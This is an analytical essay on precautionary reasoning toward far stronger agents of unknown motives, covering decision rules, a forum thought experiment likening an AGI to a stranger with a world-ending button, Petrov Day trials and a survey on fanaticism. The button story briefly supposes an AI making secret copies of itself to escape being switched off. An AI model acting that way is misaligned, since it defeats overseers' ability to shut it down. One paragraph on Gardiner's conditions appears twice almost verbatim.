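# Precaution toward far more powerful agents whose motives are unknown: the argument and its critics

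## The argument, its two main objections and the decision rules behind them

The precautionary argument holds that people should deny power to a much stronger agent, or avoid its notice, when they do not know what it wants and could not undo the harm it might do. The agent may be a god, an extraterrestrial civilization, an advanced AI system, a foreign fleet or a human ruler. Philosophers, economists and lawyers developed most of the relevant theory for regulating drugs, chemicals and power stations, where the unknown is a causal mechanism rather than a motive. The theory applies fairly well to powerful agents, and so does an old dispute about whether ignorance can be a reason for anything.

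The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. There is a power gap: the agent has, or will gain if we allow it, enough capability to decide our fate without effective resistance.
2. We do not know the agent's motives.
3. If those motives are harmful, the loss is irreversible.
4. We still have the option to refuse, by withholding the power or by staying out of sight.

Therefore we should refuse, at least until we know more.

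All four premises appear in the forum post *Existentially relevant thought experiment*, about a stranger with a button that kills everyone. The premises only describe a situation, so the conclusion that one should refuse also needs a rule for choosing when the outcomes are clear but their probabilities are not. Refusing usually has a downside too, which premise 4 leaves out.

The symmetry objection starts from premise 2. If we really know nothing about the agent's motives, we have no more reason to expect great harm from it than great benefit. Critics of Pascal's wager, the argument for believing in God because the possible reward is infinite, similarly reply that there might be a god who rewards unbelief. A second form of the objection is that caution may be as risky as action, because refusing might provoke the agent or leave us exposed to some other danger.

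The overreach objection is that the argument proves too much. An airline passenger gives a stranger in the cockpit the power to kill everyone on the plane, knows nothing of the stranger's state of mind, and could not undo a crash. Nearly everyone flies anyway. Defenders of the argument have to explain what makes the pilot different. Otherwise the argument also rules out flying, which would mean something is wrong with it.

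### The break-even probability

Suppose that refusing leaves us where we are, with a value of 0. Accepting brings a gain G if the agent is friendly and a loss L if it is harmful. The probability of harm is p.

| | Agent is friendly (probability 1 − p) | Agent is harmful (probability p) |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 0 | 0 |
| Accept | G | −L |

The expected value of accepting is (1 − p)G − pL. Refusing is better when this falls below 0, which means G < p(G + L), or

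p > G/(G + L).

The right-hand side is the break-even probability. If the loss is 99 times the gain, it equals G/(G + 99G), or 1%. Someone who puts the chance of harm at 2% should then refuse, even though they consider friendly motives 49 times likelier than harmful ones. This is the strongest form of the argument because it doesn't assume that the agent is probably hostile. But it depends on the ratio of the stakes. The threshold is 50% if G equals L, and 99% if the gain is 99 times the loss. A critic who persuades us that the possible benefit is as large as the possible harm therefore removes most of the case for refusing.

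Refusal may also carry an expected loss of its own, D: the diseases a friendly agent would have cured, say, or the rival who attacks because we turned down an ally. If D is the same whatever the agent's motives, refusing is worth −D in both columns. It is better than accepting when (1 − p)G − pL < −D, which rearranges to

p > (G + D)/(G + L).

If L stays at 99G and D is 9G, the threshold rises from 1% to 10%. If D is 49G, the threshold is 50%. Once D reaches L, no probability of harm can justify refusing.

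In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) uses this kind of calculation to argue for developing superintelligence. He compares the choice to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette, because about 170,000 people die every day without superintelligence. In his simplest model, people live 40 more years on average if nobody builds it and 1,400 if somebody does and it goes well. Building it raises life expectancy if (1 − p) × 1,400 > 40, where p is the risk of annihilation, so for any p below about 97%. This is G/(G + L) with G = 1,360 and L = 40. L is small because the baseline already includes death from ageing, so a catastrophe takes only 40 years from each person.

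The arithmetic is correct but very sensitive to its inputs. If success added 20 years instead of 1,360, the threshold would drop to 33%. Bostrom also counts only people now alive and leaves future generations for other work, which keeps L small. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the position abhorrent in present circumstances. The model still shows how much premise 4 can matter. Someone who treats refusal as the safe baseline assumes that D is close to zero and needs to defend that assumption separately.

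### Choosing without a probability

Everything so far requires a value for p, and premise 2 seems to rule one out. Decision theorists call a choice one under risk when the chooser can assign probabilities to the possible outcomes, and one under ignorance when the chooser knows the outcomes but can't assign them probabilities. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* instead calls the second case "uncertainty" and keeps "ignorance" for cases in which even the list of outcomes is incomplete. In the essay *‘We simply do not know’* (2024), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein borrows the philosopher Jon Elster's example of whether Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000. A political scientist could give a probability if pressed, but nobody would act on it. We may be equally unable to give a usable probability for the motives of an agent nobody has met.

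The principle of indifference assigns equal probability to possibilities when we have no evidence favoring any of them. That sets p at 1/2, so accepting is worth (G − L)/2, and we should refuse whenever L is larger than G. Maximin is the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst result of accepting is −L and the worst result of refusing is 0, so anyone who follows maximin refuses however large G is, even if the agent would end all disease.

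Minimax regret takes missed gains into account. The chooser finds the regret for each payoff by subtracting it from the best payoff in its column, then takes the option whose largest regret is smaller. Refusing a friendly agent leaves a regret of G and accepting a harmful one leaves a regret of L, so the chooser again refuses when L is larger than G. Once D is included, refusing requires L to exceed G + 2D under indifference and minimax regret, but only D under maximin.

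The principle of indifference gives different answers depending on how we sort the motives. Take G = 3 and L = 2. With two kinds of agent, friendly and harmful, accepting is worth 3/2 − 2/2 = 1/2, so we accept. Now split the harmful kind into agents that hate us and agents that neither like nor dislike us but may harm us in pursuing something else. Each of the three kinds gets a probability of 1/3, so accepting is worth 3/3 − 4/3 = −1/3 and we refuse, even though we have learned nothing new about the agent. Splitting the friendly kind can also turn refusal into acceptance. With G = 2 and L = 3, we refuse if there are two kinds, but if we divide friendly agents into benevolent ones and ones that merely profit from trade, the value of accepting rises to 4/3 − 3/3 = 1/3.

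The sorting problem is serious when gains and losses are similar in size, as the symmetry objection claims they are. It matters much less when L is 99G, because the threshold is then 1% and any sorting into two or three kinds puts p at 33% or more. To reverse the verdict in that case, a critic would need more than 99 kinds of friendly agent for each harmful kind.

The philosopher Johan Gustafsson doubts that replacing indifference with any other plausible rule would avoid the problem. *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature* (Gustafsson 2022) proves that no rule for choice under ignorance can satisfy five attractive conditions together. One of them is that splitting a state of the world into two duplicates never changes the ranking of the options. Maximin meets that condition but fails another, which is that an option should rank higher if it is at least as good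 in every state and better in some state. For example, suppose a harmful agent will get its power whether we refuse or not. Refusing then yields 0 or −L, and accepting yields G or −L. Accepting can only help, but the worst cases are equal, so maximin gives no reason to prefer it.

Some economists and philosophers defend assigning equal probabilities. Sinn (1980), in *A Rehabilitation of the Principle of Insufficient Reason*, derives them from two of the axioms behind expected utility, for a chooser who knows the possible states but nothing about their plausibility. Sunstein finds them arbitrary, because someone with no evidence has no reason to think the possibilities equally likely either. Schwarz, in *Gustafsson on decision-making under ignorance*, doubts that choice without probabilities ever occurs, since even vague degrees of belief are probabilities of a kind. He also considers every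 rule that does without probabilities terrible. Sunstein answers that anyone can infer probabilities from behaviour, including that of his two Labradors around cars and strangers, but that this does not make the numbers worth acting on.

In practice a chooser can often avoid taking sides, because the decision depends only on whether p is above or below the threshold. If L is 99G and p is somewhere between 2% and 30%, refusing is better across the whole range. Sunstein recommends this kind of break-even analysis for bounded uncertainty but concedes that it fails when the range covers nearly everything from 0 to 100%. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) raises a similar difficulty for the proposal to protect any AI system whose probability of sentience passes a threshold: the threshold doesn't help if we cannot confidently place a system above or below it. Likewise,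 someone who insists that we know nothing about the agent's motives cannot use the break-even argument or any other argument that depends on p.

### Is it rational to plan for the worst case?

Maximin would fill the gap, since it needs no probabilities and always favours refusal when refusal is safe. The economist John Harsanyi thought the rule absurd and criticised John Rawls for deriving principles of justice from it. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality* (1975), Harsanyi imagines a New Yorker with two job offers, a tedious and badly paid one at home and an excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight the next day. Because the plane might crash, maximin requires the New Yorker to stay, however unlikely the crash and however good the job. A follower of maximin also could not cross a street, drive over a bridge or get married. Harsanyi argues that the rule violates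 continuity, because it is irrational to let behaviour depend wholly on an unlikely misfortune, whatever probability one assigns to it.

A defender of maximin can fairly reply that we know roughly how often planes crash, so the example is a choice under risk, where maximin isn't needed. Schwarz has another example that avoids this reply. Two people find a discarded plastic bag in a park. One offers the other a million pounds, unless the bag holds a red tetrahedron marked "R.H.S." in green, in which case the other must pay a penny. We have no statistics on what such bags contain, but maximin still requires refusing the offer, because accepting it could lose a penny.

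The philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed a restricted maximin in 2006, building on conditions that Rawls had suggested. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets it out, the rule applies only if:

- knowledge of the probabilities is impossible or extremely insecure;
- the choosers care relatively little for gains above the minimum that caution guarantees;
- the options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes;
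- the outcomes under consideration are "realistic", so that only credible threats count.

Gardiner's own example is a choice between two gambles. The first ends in either $100 or being shot, and the second in either $50 or a slap on the wrist. With no idea of the odds, most people would choose the second. The flight to Chicago example fails Gardiner's first two conditions, and the tetrahedron example fails the last.

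This saves maximin from the absurd cases, but it requires a rough judgement about probability, because calling a threat realistic implies that its probability is not negligible. Under Gardiner's conditions, G in the decision table is small, L is enormous and p is not negligible. The break-even probability is then tiny and p probably exceeds it, in which case expected value also favours refusal. This fits Harsanyi's earlier argument that maximin gives sensible results only where it roughly agrees with expected utility. Gardiner's defenders can reply, with an argument the encyclopedia credits to Jonathan Aldred, that some outcomes may be so bad that no gain can outweigh them, and then there is no ratio of G to L to put into the formula.

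Other critics think the conditions make the rule too easy to accept. Sunstein notes that people should of course remove an uncertain danger of catastrophe if they can do so for almost nothing, but that real disputes are seldom like this. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) denies that Gardiner's principle captures our intuitions even about its central environmental cases and claims that a few ordinary practices from navigation do better. The condition about gains seems to me the weakest point when the stronger agent is supposed to be capable of great good, because someone who expects it to end disease cannot also say that the forgone gains matter little.

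The condition about gains is the hardest to meet when the stronger agent might do great good, because someone who expects it to end disease cannot also say that giving up the gains matters little.

Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, calls the rule "a terrible idea" for regulation in general but attractive under a few special conditions. The 2024 essay adds an objection about budgets. A society might face 10, 20 or 1,000 hazards, each with a catastrophic worst case and no known probability, alongside other grave hazards whose probabilities run as high as 90%. If it paid to remove even one of the possible catastrophes, it might have nothing left to address the more probable hazards. Sunstein still accepts strong protective measures when one option's worst case is far worse than the other's and caution costs little, and thinks some decisions about AI may qualify.

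### Weak and strong precaution

Governments encounter these questions through the precautionary principle, a family of rules that call for protective action against serious harm before anyone has proved the harm likely. Weak versions only rule out uncertainty as an excuse for delay. Under the Rio Declaration of 1992, for example, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage. The stronger Wingspread statement of 1998 requires precautionary measures once an activity raises threats of harm to health or the environment, and it puts the burden of proof on the activity's proponent. *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025) describes a similar reversal in an article by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, which starts from the premise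 that powerful AI will wipe us out and then looks for what could save us.

The precautionary argument resembles the strong version of the precautionary principle, since the agent, or whoever wants to empower it, must first show that its motives are good. In *The Paralyzing Principle*, Sunstein (2002) does not object to weak precaution, but he argues that strong precaution forbids every option, including doing nothing. Strict testing of new medicines keeps out dangerous drugs, but it also delays useful ones, and some patients die waiting. A ban on nuclear power means burning more coal. Regulatory spending can also cause deaths by making people poorer and therefore less healthy, with estimates ranging from one death per $7 million spent to one per $50 million. For example, a stricter American limit on arsenic in drinking water would have cost over $200 million a year and might have saved as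 few as six lives annually, while by the most pessimistic estimate that spending could have caused about 30 deaths a year. Strong precaution would rule out the stricter limit for that reason, but it would also rule out keeping the old limit, under which the worst case was over 100 deaths a year.

This is the symmetry objection applied to refusing, and it corresponds to a large D in the formula. The encyclopedia reports a reply from the economist Alan Randall, who argues that the objection rests on two hidden assumptions, that any risk at all triggers the principle and that the risks of acting and not acting are usually about equal. Most versions of the principle require a severe threat, and studies of past regulatory failures suggest that the risks are often lopsided. The philosopher Daniel Steel turns this point into a consistency test, under which a version of the principle may recommend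 a precaution only if that version does not also recommend against it. Refusing a stronger agent passes the test unless the refusal might cause a disaster as bad and as credible as the one we fear.

Caution "because we do not know" can reflect two attitudes. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes ambiguity aversion, which means deciding as if unknown probabilities were unfavourable, from risk avoidance, which means giving bad outcomes extra weight. The precautionary argument draws on both, since the agent's unknown motives create ambiguity and irreversible loss is a reason to avoid risk. Someone with precise probabilities can still be risk-avoidant, so learning more about the agent need not end the case for caution.

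Neither attitude answers the complaint that our ignorance covers good surprises as much as bad ones. The economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin answered it in 2013, and *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) restates their answer formally. They compare an option whose consequences we understand with one that depends heavily on "unknown unknowns". If most surprises are unpleasant, an analysis that includes only the known risks will underestimate the harm from the poorly understood option, and precaution corrects the error. The argument therefore depends on whether most surprises are in fact unpleasant. For a new chemical, a regulator can look at what earlier chemicals did. For an agent of unknown motives, the corresponding evidence would be how often much stronger parties have harmed weaker ones in comparable cases, and anyone who cites that evidence is no longer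 arguing from ignorance alone.

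## A stranger with a button that kills everyone

The thought experiment with the lethal button appeared on LessWrong, an online forum whose members discuss reasoning and the dangers of AI. A man is alone in a room with one window. Pressing a button on the ceiling would kill everyone on Earth except him and 1,000 people of his choice. The button's position makes it very unlikely that he will press it by accident. All you know about him is that he is healthy and above average in intelligence. You can't talk to him, and you can't use any technology that the story doesn't mention. He sometimes walks past the window, where a sniper has a clear shot and is waiting for your order. You must decide whether to have him killed, and nobody will hold your decision against you.

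The post gives a case for each answer. The man has done nothing wrong so far, and he is a conscious being whose life matters. But he might want to be free to reshape the Earth with his companions, he might think that animals and plants would do better without humanity, or he might be a fugitive who wants the manhunt to end.

When the post was written, its author had asked 20 people the question, all living in the Netherlands. Sixteen said to kill the stranger, three said to spare him and one didn't know. This is weak evidence for what the author calls a near consensus. The 20 weren't a random sample, and even if they had been, the true share in favour of killing could be anywhere from about 58% to 92%. If they heard the options as the post words them, they heard three motives for pressing the button and none for leaving it alone. The author didn't vary the story, for example by having the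 button kill only ten people or by making the man's character known, so we can't tell which feature of it produced the answers.

The story is an analogy for AI. The man stands for an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with the full range of abilities of a capable mind. The button stands for any way it might cause human extinction, such as an engineered virus. The sniper stands for our chance to switch the system off, which lasts only until it has made secret copies of itself elsewhere. The author used a human because most people readily accept that a stranger has moral value, but many don't accept that a machine does. The author concludes that even a conscious AI system should have no rights, such as privacy, and no free access to the world until we have very strong guarantees that it will protect us.

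Readers were unimpressed. One doubted that anyone could learn about the real world from a fictional choice between two options, and thought the right person to shoot was whoever had installed the button. Muffett, in *Two posts from 2014*, similarly proposed shooting the button in an older version of the puzzle, where you have a gun and are locked in a room with a man whose finger is poised over a button that will start a nuclear war.

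Shooting is easier to justify in the older version, because the man's finger over the button is evidence of what he intends. The man in the LessWrong post has given no sign of wanting to press anything. If killing him is right, it must be because he could kill everyone and we don't know his motives, so the story is a fairly pure example of the precautionary argument.

### The button has no good use

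The argument succeeds here largely because of how the case is set up. If the man is friendly, he leaves the button alone and we are no better off, so the gain G is zero. Killing him still does some harm, D, so the break-even probability (G + D)/(G + L) becomes D/L. The loss L, if he presses the button, is about eight billion deaths. If his death counts the same as any other, we should kill him as soon as the chance of his pressing exceeds one in eight billion. If killing an innocent person is instead as bad as letting a million people die, the threshold is one in 8,000, and many people would put the chance higher than that for a stranger they knew nothing about.

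The symmetry objection doesn't work against this, because the man's good motives can't benefit us, even if our ignorance leaves them as open as bad ones. Someone who rejects the killing has to say that some acts are wrong however many lives they save, and then D isn't a number we can divide by L. The three people who would spare him may have held this view.

The result changes once the man can also help. If a second button on the ceiling would end all disease, and that benefit were a tenth as large as the harm from the first button, the break-even probability would rise from zero to 0.1/1.1, or about 9%, leaving D aside. The author admits that an AI system, unlike the man, could choose to improve our lives, and calls this an important difference. But it also means that the near consensus, which is about a man who can only do harm, doesn't show what people think about powerful AI. To learn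 that, the author would have to ask again about a man who has both buttons.

### Nobody could be so certain

Another commenter accepted that the man should die if the facts were as described, but argued that no human could be absolutely certain that the button exists and works. The commenter thought the same uncertainty would apply in any of the real situations the author has in mind.

We can include this doubt in the calculation by letting c be the probability that the story about the button is true. Killing is then better if c × p is greater than D/L. With D/L at one in eight billion, even a c of one in 1,000 makes almost no practical difference, because killing is still better if p is above one in eight million. A person who followed this rule would therefore kill a stranger because of a far-fetched story, as long as it involved enough deaths and they couldn't almost completely rule it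 out. Gardiner's requirement that a threat be realistic excludes such cases, and I think most people apply something like it without noticing.

The thought experiment assumes that what you're told about the button is true. In real life, if someone tells you that a man can kill everyone and urges you to have him shot before he passes the window, the most likely explanation is that your informant is mistaken or wants him dead. Your order to the sniper can't be undone any more than a press of the button can, so you also need a defence against being fooled.

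Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel in the Soviet forces, faced this problem on 26 September 1983, when a warning system reported five incoming American missiles while he was on duty. His job was to pass the report on as an attack, but he correctly called it a false alarm. Besides being reluctant to start a war, he had reasons to doubt the warning. The satellite system was new and he didn't fully trust it, ground radar showed nothing, and he expected a real first strike to involve hundreds of missiles.

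### Refusing a button and killing its owner

In the LessWrong story, the man already has the button, so it is too late to refuse him that power. The only way to take the button from him is to kill him.

This matters a great deal for D. If the man had asked us to install the button, we could have refused with almost no harm to him, and he would have had no complaint, because nobody has a claim to a device that kills everyone. But he does have a claim to his life, and killing him would take it away because of something he might do. Ordinary ideas about self-defence also require some sign of a threat from the person one kills, and he has given none. Someone can therefore fully accept the precautionary argument against giving him the button and still reject killing him.

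The author's proposals about AI fall on both sides of this line. Withholding privacy from a system is closer to refusing the button, and anyone who would accept killing the man should find it easy to accept. Switching off a conscious system is closer to the sniper's shot, at least if nobody can switch it on again. The poll covered only the shot, so it can't show whether the three people who chose to spare the man would have agreed to install the button, though I doubt any of them would.

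### People who already have such power

Ben Pace (2020), in *Honoring Petrov Day on LessWrong, in 2020*, points out that presidents, generals and the commanders of nuclear submarines had the ability to end the world during the Cold War. Most of us know little more about a submarine commander than about the man in the room. If enormous power and unknown motives were enough to justify killing someone, they would justify shooting submarine commanders, which hardly anyone supports.

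This is the overreach objection, and it has several replies. A commander goes through years of selection and training, so somebody knows a good deal about his motives even if the public doesn't. He can't save himself and 1,000 friends, and a nuclear war would probably kill his family. His weapons also have a purpose. One reader commenting on Pace's announcement argued that a country which has promised never to fire back invites attack. If so, G is above zero for nuclear weapons, though people disagree about how far. Shooting the commander also wouldn't remove the weapons. Another officer would take over, and the shooting might itself start a war, which makes D very large.

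All of these replies bring in information that the thought experiment leaves out. The objection is therefore right that a stranger's power and our ignorance of their motives are not enough to justify killing them. But it doesn't count against milder precautions, such as having fewer submarines rather than shooting their commanders.

The record of such people is encouraging, but they had a reason for restraint that the man in the room lacks. A commenter on *Petrov Day Retrospective* (2021) notes that, like Petrov, no head of a nuclear-armed state has pressed the button since 1945, including Stalin and Mao. The commenter thinks very few people would start a nuclear war that doesn't benefit them. Another reader adds that dozens of drivers have a clear chance to run over a pedestrian every day, and none of them takes it. Someone replied that a driver who did so would suffer for it personally.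 A leader who started a nuclear war would too, whereas the man in the room would keep the Earth.

The record is also short. If the chance of somebody starting a nuclear war had been 3.6% every year since 1945, there would still have been about a 5% chance of getting this far without one. Pace mentions a list of 60 close calls by the Global Catastrophic Risks Institute. And if a war had killed everyone, nobody would be here to count the years, so anyone looking back will find no such war, however high the risk was. What we know about nuclear leaders makes a high yearly risk unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a yearly risk that would be alarming over a century.

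### What happened when people were given a button

LessWrong's members have celebrated 26 September as Petrov Day since 2007, and some of their gatherings include a red button that ends the party if anyone presses it. In 2019 the forum's administrators made a larger version. They sent selected users codes that could take down the site's front page for 24 hours, and asked them not to use the codes. Each user's code was different, so everyone would know who had used one.

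| Year | Who could press | Would others know who pressed? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 125 users | Yes | Nobody pressed |
| 2020 | 270 users | Yes | Page went down after a deceptive message |
| 2021 | 200 users on two sites | Yes | Nobody pressed |
| 2022 | Users above a falling score | No | Page went down twice |

The first trial, in 2019, went well. *Follow-Up to Petrov Day, 2019* (2019) expressed the hope that hundreds of users would refrain every year and build a tradition of not taking unilateral action.

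In 2020, Pace more than doubled the number of code holders and included many people he had never met. He put the chance of losing the page at 20%, down from 40% the year before. One of the holders asked on Facebook whether to press the button. Somebody who read the post then wrote to him and other users from an account with "admin" in its name. The sender told them that they belonged to a special group of 30, and that the site would go down unless at least five of them entered their codes within half an hour. The holder who had posted on Facebook entered his code about seven minutes later, and the page went down.

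The organisers had looked for people who wouldn't want to take the page down. Pace admitted afterwards that he hadn't considered that somebody might do it without meaning to. The holder was an imperfect example of good intentions, since he had been open to arguments for pressing and saw the whole thing as a game. One reader thought he would have done it eventually even without the trick. Still, when he entered the code, he seems to have believed that he was keeping the site up. The precautionary argument is about unknown motives, but a holder whose motives we know and like can still end the world if someone deceives him.

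In 2021, LessWrong held the next trial with the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good. A hundred users of each site received codes for taking down the other one, and nobody used them. However, only 70 of the EA Forum's recipients and 30 of LessWrong's opened the email, so at most about 100 people were choosing not to use their codes. Spam filters may have caught many of the unopened emails.

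*Petrov Day Retrospective*, by an organiser, counts the year as a failure despite the result, because some of the 200 had never wanted to take part. *Clarifying the Petrov Day Exercise*, by one of the EA Forum's code holders, had complained on the day that the event looked too much like a game or a social experiment and should have let people choose to join. The EA Forum's account, *Petrov Day Retrospective 2021* (2021), says some people loved the event and others criticised it sharply.

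In 2022, the organisers made pressing the button anonymous and opened it to anyone with enough karma, the score users earn when others vote for their writing. The required score started above 2,300 and fell through the day. The page went down in less than three hours, when about 290 users should have had access. A bug had also given access to users with exactly zero karma, and one of them pressed the button. The organisers restored the page and carried on. It went down again with two hours and 27 minutes left, when the required score was 200 and 1,504 users qualified.

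The organisers took some comfort from this. That day, 335 users with more than 300 karma had visited the site, and the page had stayed up until users with less karma could press the button. But a user with high karma might have waited until there were more possible suspects. The karma required to press also reached 300 in the middle of the night in Europe. Even if all 335 users had the chance to press and declined, the result is compatible with each having had a nearly 0.9% probability of pressing.

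A smaller experiment on an effective altruism Facebook page added a financial stake. The organiser promised $100 each to two charities, the Against Malaria Foundation and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, unless someone "nuked" one of them. If only one charity was nuked, it would get nothing and the other would get $300. At 23:23, just over half an hour before the end, someone nuked the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Nobody retaliated, so the malaria charity received $300. The attack raised the total donation from $200 to $300, so it may have been generous. The result shows that people behave differently when pressing the button gains them something they want.

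### One person is enough

The risk from a button depends heavily on how many people have one. Let q be the probability that any one holder presses it in a given period, and n the number of holders. If they decide independently, the chance that none of them presses is (1 − q) multiplied by itself n times. The chance that at least one does is therefore

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

| Chance that one holder presses (q) | 10 holders | 100 holders | 1,000 holders | 10,000 holders |
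|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

While the risk is small, it grows almost in proportion to the number of holders. It passes 50% when n reaches about 0.69/q, which is 69 holders if q is 1% and 693 if q is 0.1%. With enough holders, disaster is almost certain even if each one is very likely harmless. To keep the total risk under 1% with 1,000 holders, each must be about 99.999% reliable.

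The same formula applies to one person who holds the button for many years. Suppose the man in the room has 40 years to live. If he has a 0.1% chance of pressing it each year, the chance that he ever does is about 3.9%. At 1% a year, it is 33%. Someone who spares him because he looks calm today ignores the risk in later years.

Real holders aren't equally dangerous, which makes screening worthwhile. If 99 of 100 people would never press and one has a 10% chance of doing so, the average q is 0.1% and the total risk is 10%, close to the 9.5% in the table. Screening out that one person would remove the whole risk. If all 100 have the same 0.1% chance, screening can't single anyone out, and the only way to reduce the risk is to have fewer buttons.

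Real holders also don't decide independently. If they all follow the same leader, or all think alike, the chance that at least one presses can be as low as q, because either everyone presses or nobody does. But a deceptive message sent to all of them raises q for every holder at once, and fooling one of them is enough for the button to be pressed.

The actual n can also be larger than the official figure. In 2022 a programming error gave the button to people the organisers had meant to exclude. After the 2020 trial, a commenter on Pace's announcement remarked that 270 people might have direct access, "but the entire world has indirect access", since anyone can try to trick a holder. Another commenter concluded that nobody should build such buttons, because sooner or later there will be a compelling reason to press one. This applies the precautionary argument to the button instead of the man,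 without killing anyone.

We can use the trials to estimate q for a web page. If we leave out the unopened emails of 2021, about 495 people held codes in the first three years and one person used theirs, so q was roughly 0.2% per person per day. At that rate, the chance of losing the page was 22% with the 125 holders of 2019 and 42% with the 270 of 2020. We should therefore expect about one failure in three years, and we don't need to suppose that the 2020 holders were worse people than the others.

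### A web page is not a world

The 0.2% figure should not be used for a button that kills everyone, because it probably overstates the risk. The damage in these trials was slight and temporary. The 2021 organiser estimated the value of a day of LessWrong at $2,700 or more, based on what it would cost to run the site at market wages, and argued that a day offline was like losing a day of a major research conference. Many users disagreed, and some said they had enjoyed the broken page and the discussions about it more than they would have the ordinary one. A person who would press this button for fun might be horrified by one that killed everyone. Others might not have believed the button was real, since the web is full of joke buttons.

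The trials understate it in other ways too. The man in the room is a random stranger, whereas the organisers chose the code holders in the first three years, and in 2020 Pace spent about five hours reading the comments of those he didn't know well. Holders also knew that others would blame them by name, and that pressing could affect their chances of getting a job. One reader said that this alone was enough to stop them, so refraining didn't show they were trustworthy. The man would answer only to 1,000 people he had picked himself. He could also gain the planet by pressing, whereas the holders, except in the Facebook experiment, gained only amusement or attention.

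The trials also differ from what Petrov did. A commenter on *Petrov Day Retrospective* argued that the ritual rewards the opposite of his virtue, because Petrov defied pressure and risked punishment, while the code holders faced social pressure and did as they were told. They could pass the test by doing nothing. The 2020 message, whose recipient failed the test, came closer to Petrov's situation because it combined false information with a deadline.

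Because the errors run in both directions and we don't know their sizes, we can't adjust the result for a web page to estimate the risk to a world. The trials are better evidence about how such systems fail, which can happen even when no holder hates the forum. The 2020 failure was due to deception, and the first failure of 2022 was due to a software error that gave access to someone who shouldn't have had it.

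### How many people would want to do something terrible?

A survey bears more directly on motives. In *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, Althaus and colleagues asked 3,082 adults in the United States, Britain, China, Turkey, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia to rate three statements about extreme punishment on a seven-point scale. One was that if hell didn't exist, we should create it to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever. Another was that the respondent would personally set up a system of endless, unbearable pain for people who deserve it, if that were possible. The third was that the world should have such a system.

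Many people give careless answers in online surveys, so the researchers kept only 1,084 of the respondents. These people had passed two attention checks, given a plausible age and said that they had answered honestly. The researchers also asked what share of humanity deserves an extremely happy life and what share deserves unbearable pain forever, and they dropped anyone whose two answers added up to more than 110%.

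They then counted a person as "consistent and concerning" on a statement only if the person agreed with it, chose "forever" when asked how long the most evil people should suffer unbearable pain, and said at least 1% of humanity deserves this. For the statement about creating hell, 11–14% of respondents in the United States, Britain and Pakistan met all three conditions, as did 19–25% in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. Combining several such statements gives rates of roughly 10–14% for American respondents and 16–19% for Chinese respondents.

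Random clicking doesn't easily explain this. Three of the seven points on the scale count as agreement, "forever" was the last of eleven options, and nearly every position on the percentage slider is at 1% or above. Someone who answered all three questions at random would meet the conditions about 4% of the time (3/7 × 1/11). People who always choose the last option would usually fail the 110% test, because they would say that everyone deserves both happiness and pain.

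The answers are still noisy. In Pakistan, 51% of respondents agreed that we should create hell, 25% also chose "forever", and only 10.5% met the third condition too. Only 13% of the original Pakistani sample had passed the checks. A reader noticed that in an unfiltered table, a quarter of Chinese respondents appeared to think that at least 58% of humanity deserves eternal pain. After filtering, the top quarter's answers started at 10% of humanity instead. The reader inferred that Chinese respondents had been more careless than British and American ones, and that the filtering had probably missed some of this carelessness. The researcher who had analysed the data replied that the main results hardly changed even with everyone included. That supports the overall finding, but I wouldn't put much weight on the difference between China and the United States, because the samples weren't representative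 and came from different recruitment services.

Althaus and colleagues warn that people answer abstract hypothetical questions unreliably. They suspect that some respondents read quickly and thought they were being asked whether they were for or against evil people. They also hope that few respondents would act on their answers. But a button removes many of the usual barriers to acting on them. They suggest that the crew that bombed Hiroshima probably could not have killed its inhabitants by hand. They add that a powerful enough AI system might one day let people carry out a wish as quickly as they can answer a survey.

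If 11% of people really would create a hell, a random group of 20 would contain at least one of them about 90% of the time. That is disturbing for anyone who wants to hand out great power at random, but it doesn't give us a value of q for the man in the room. The respondents wanted to torture people they considered evil and, presumably, to leave everyone else alone, whereas his button kills everyone. Somebody might support torturing evil people and still be appalled by killing everyone.

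Someone might also press the button for reasons other than hatred. In the comments on *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, one reader objected that the Mongols didn't think their victims evil but simply wanted an empire, and blamed the imbalance of power. A co-author of the post replied that the values of whoever holds the power matter most, and that even Genghis Khan may have believed he had a divine mandate. Either way, a survey about punishment won't identify people who would kill for land or freedom. The LessWrong post suggested three motives for the man in the room, none of which was a wish to punish anyone.

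## Gods with unknown purposes

Nobody can kill an all-powerful god, as someone might have the man with the button shot, or hide from a god that knows everything. The power gap is as wide as it could be, and premise 4 of the precautionary argument, that people have the option to refuse, fails. People can still decide whether to worship such a god and whether to believe what it tells them. Philosophers of religion have long argued about both decisions, and many start by admitting that nobody can tell what a god's purposes are.

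### Pascal's wager

The French mathematician Blaise Pascal made the best-known argument about worship, in notes published after his death as the *Pensées*. Reason "can decide nothing" about whether God exists, he wrote, but everyone has to live one way or the other, so we should ask which way is the better bet. Wagering for God means believing in him, or at least taking steps that lead to belief.

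The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* distinguishes several arguments in Pascal's text. The simplest uses no probabilities. If God exists, people who wager for him gain everything and the rest end in misery. If he doesn't, everyone stays as they were. Wagering therefore can't turn out worse and might turn out far better. Pascal imagines an opponent who objects that he may be staking too much, since a religious life requires sacrifices. Pascal answers by giving God's existence a probability of 1/2, as the principle of indifference would, and arguing that a gambler at those odds should risk one life to win three, and that eternal life is worth far more than three.

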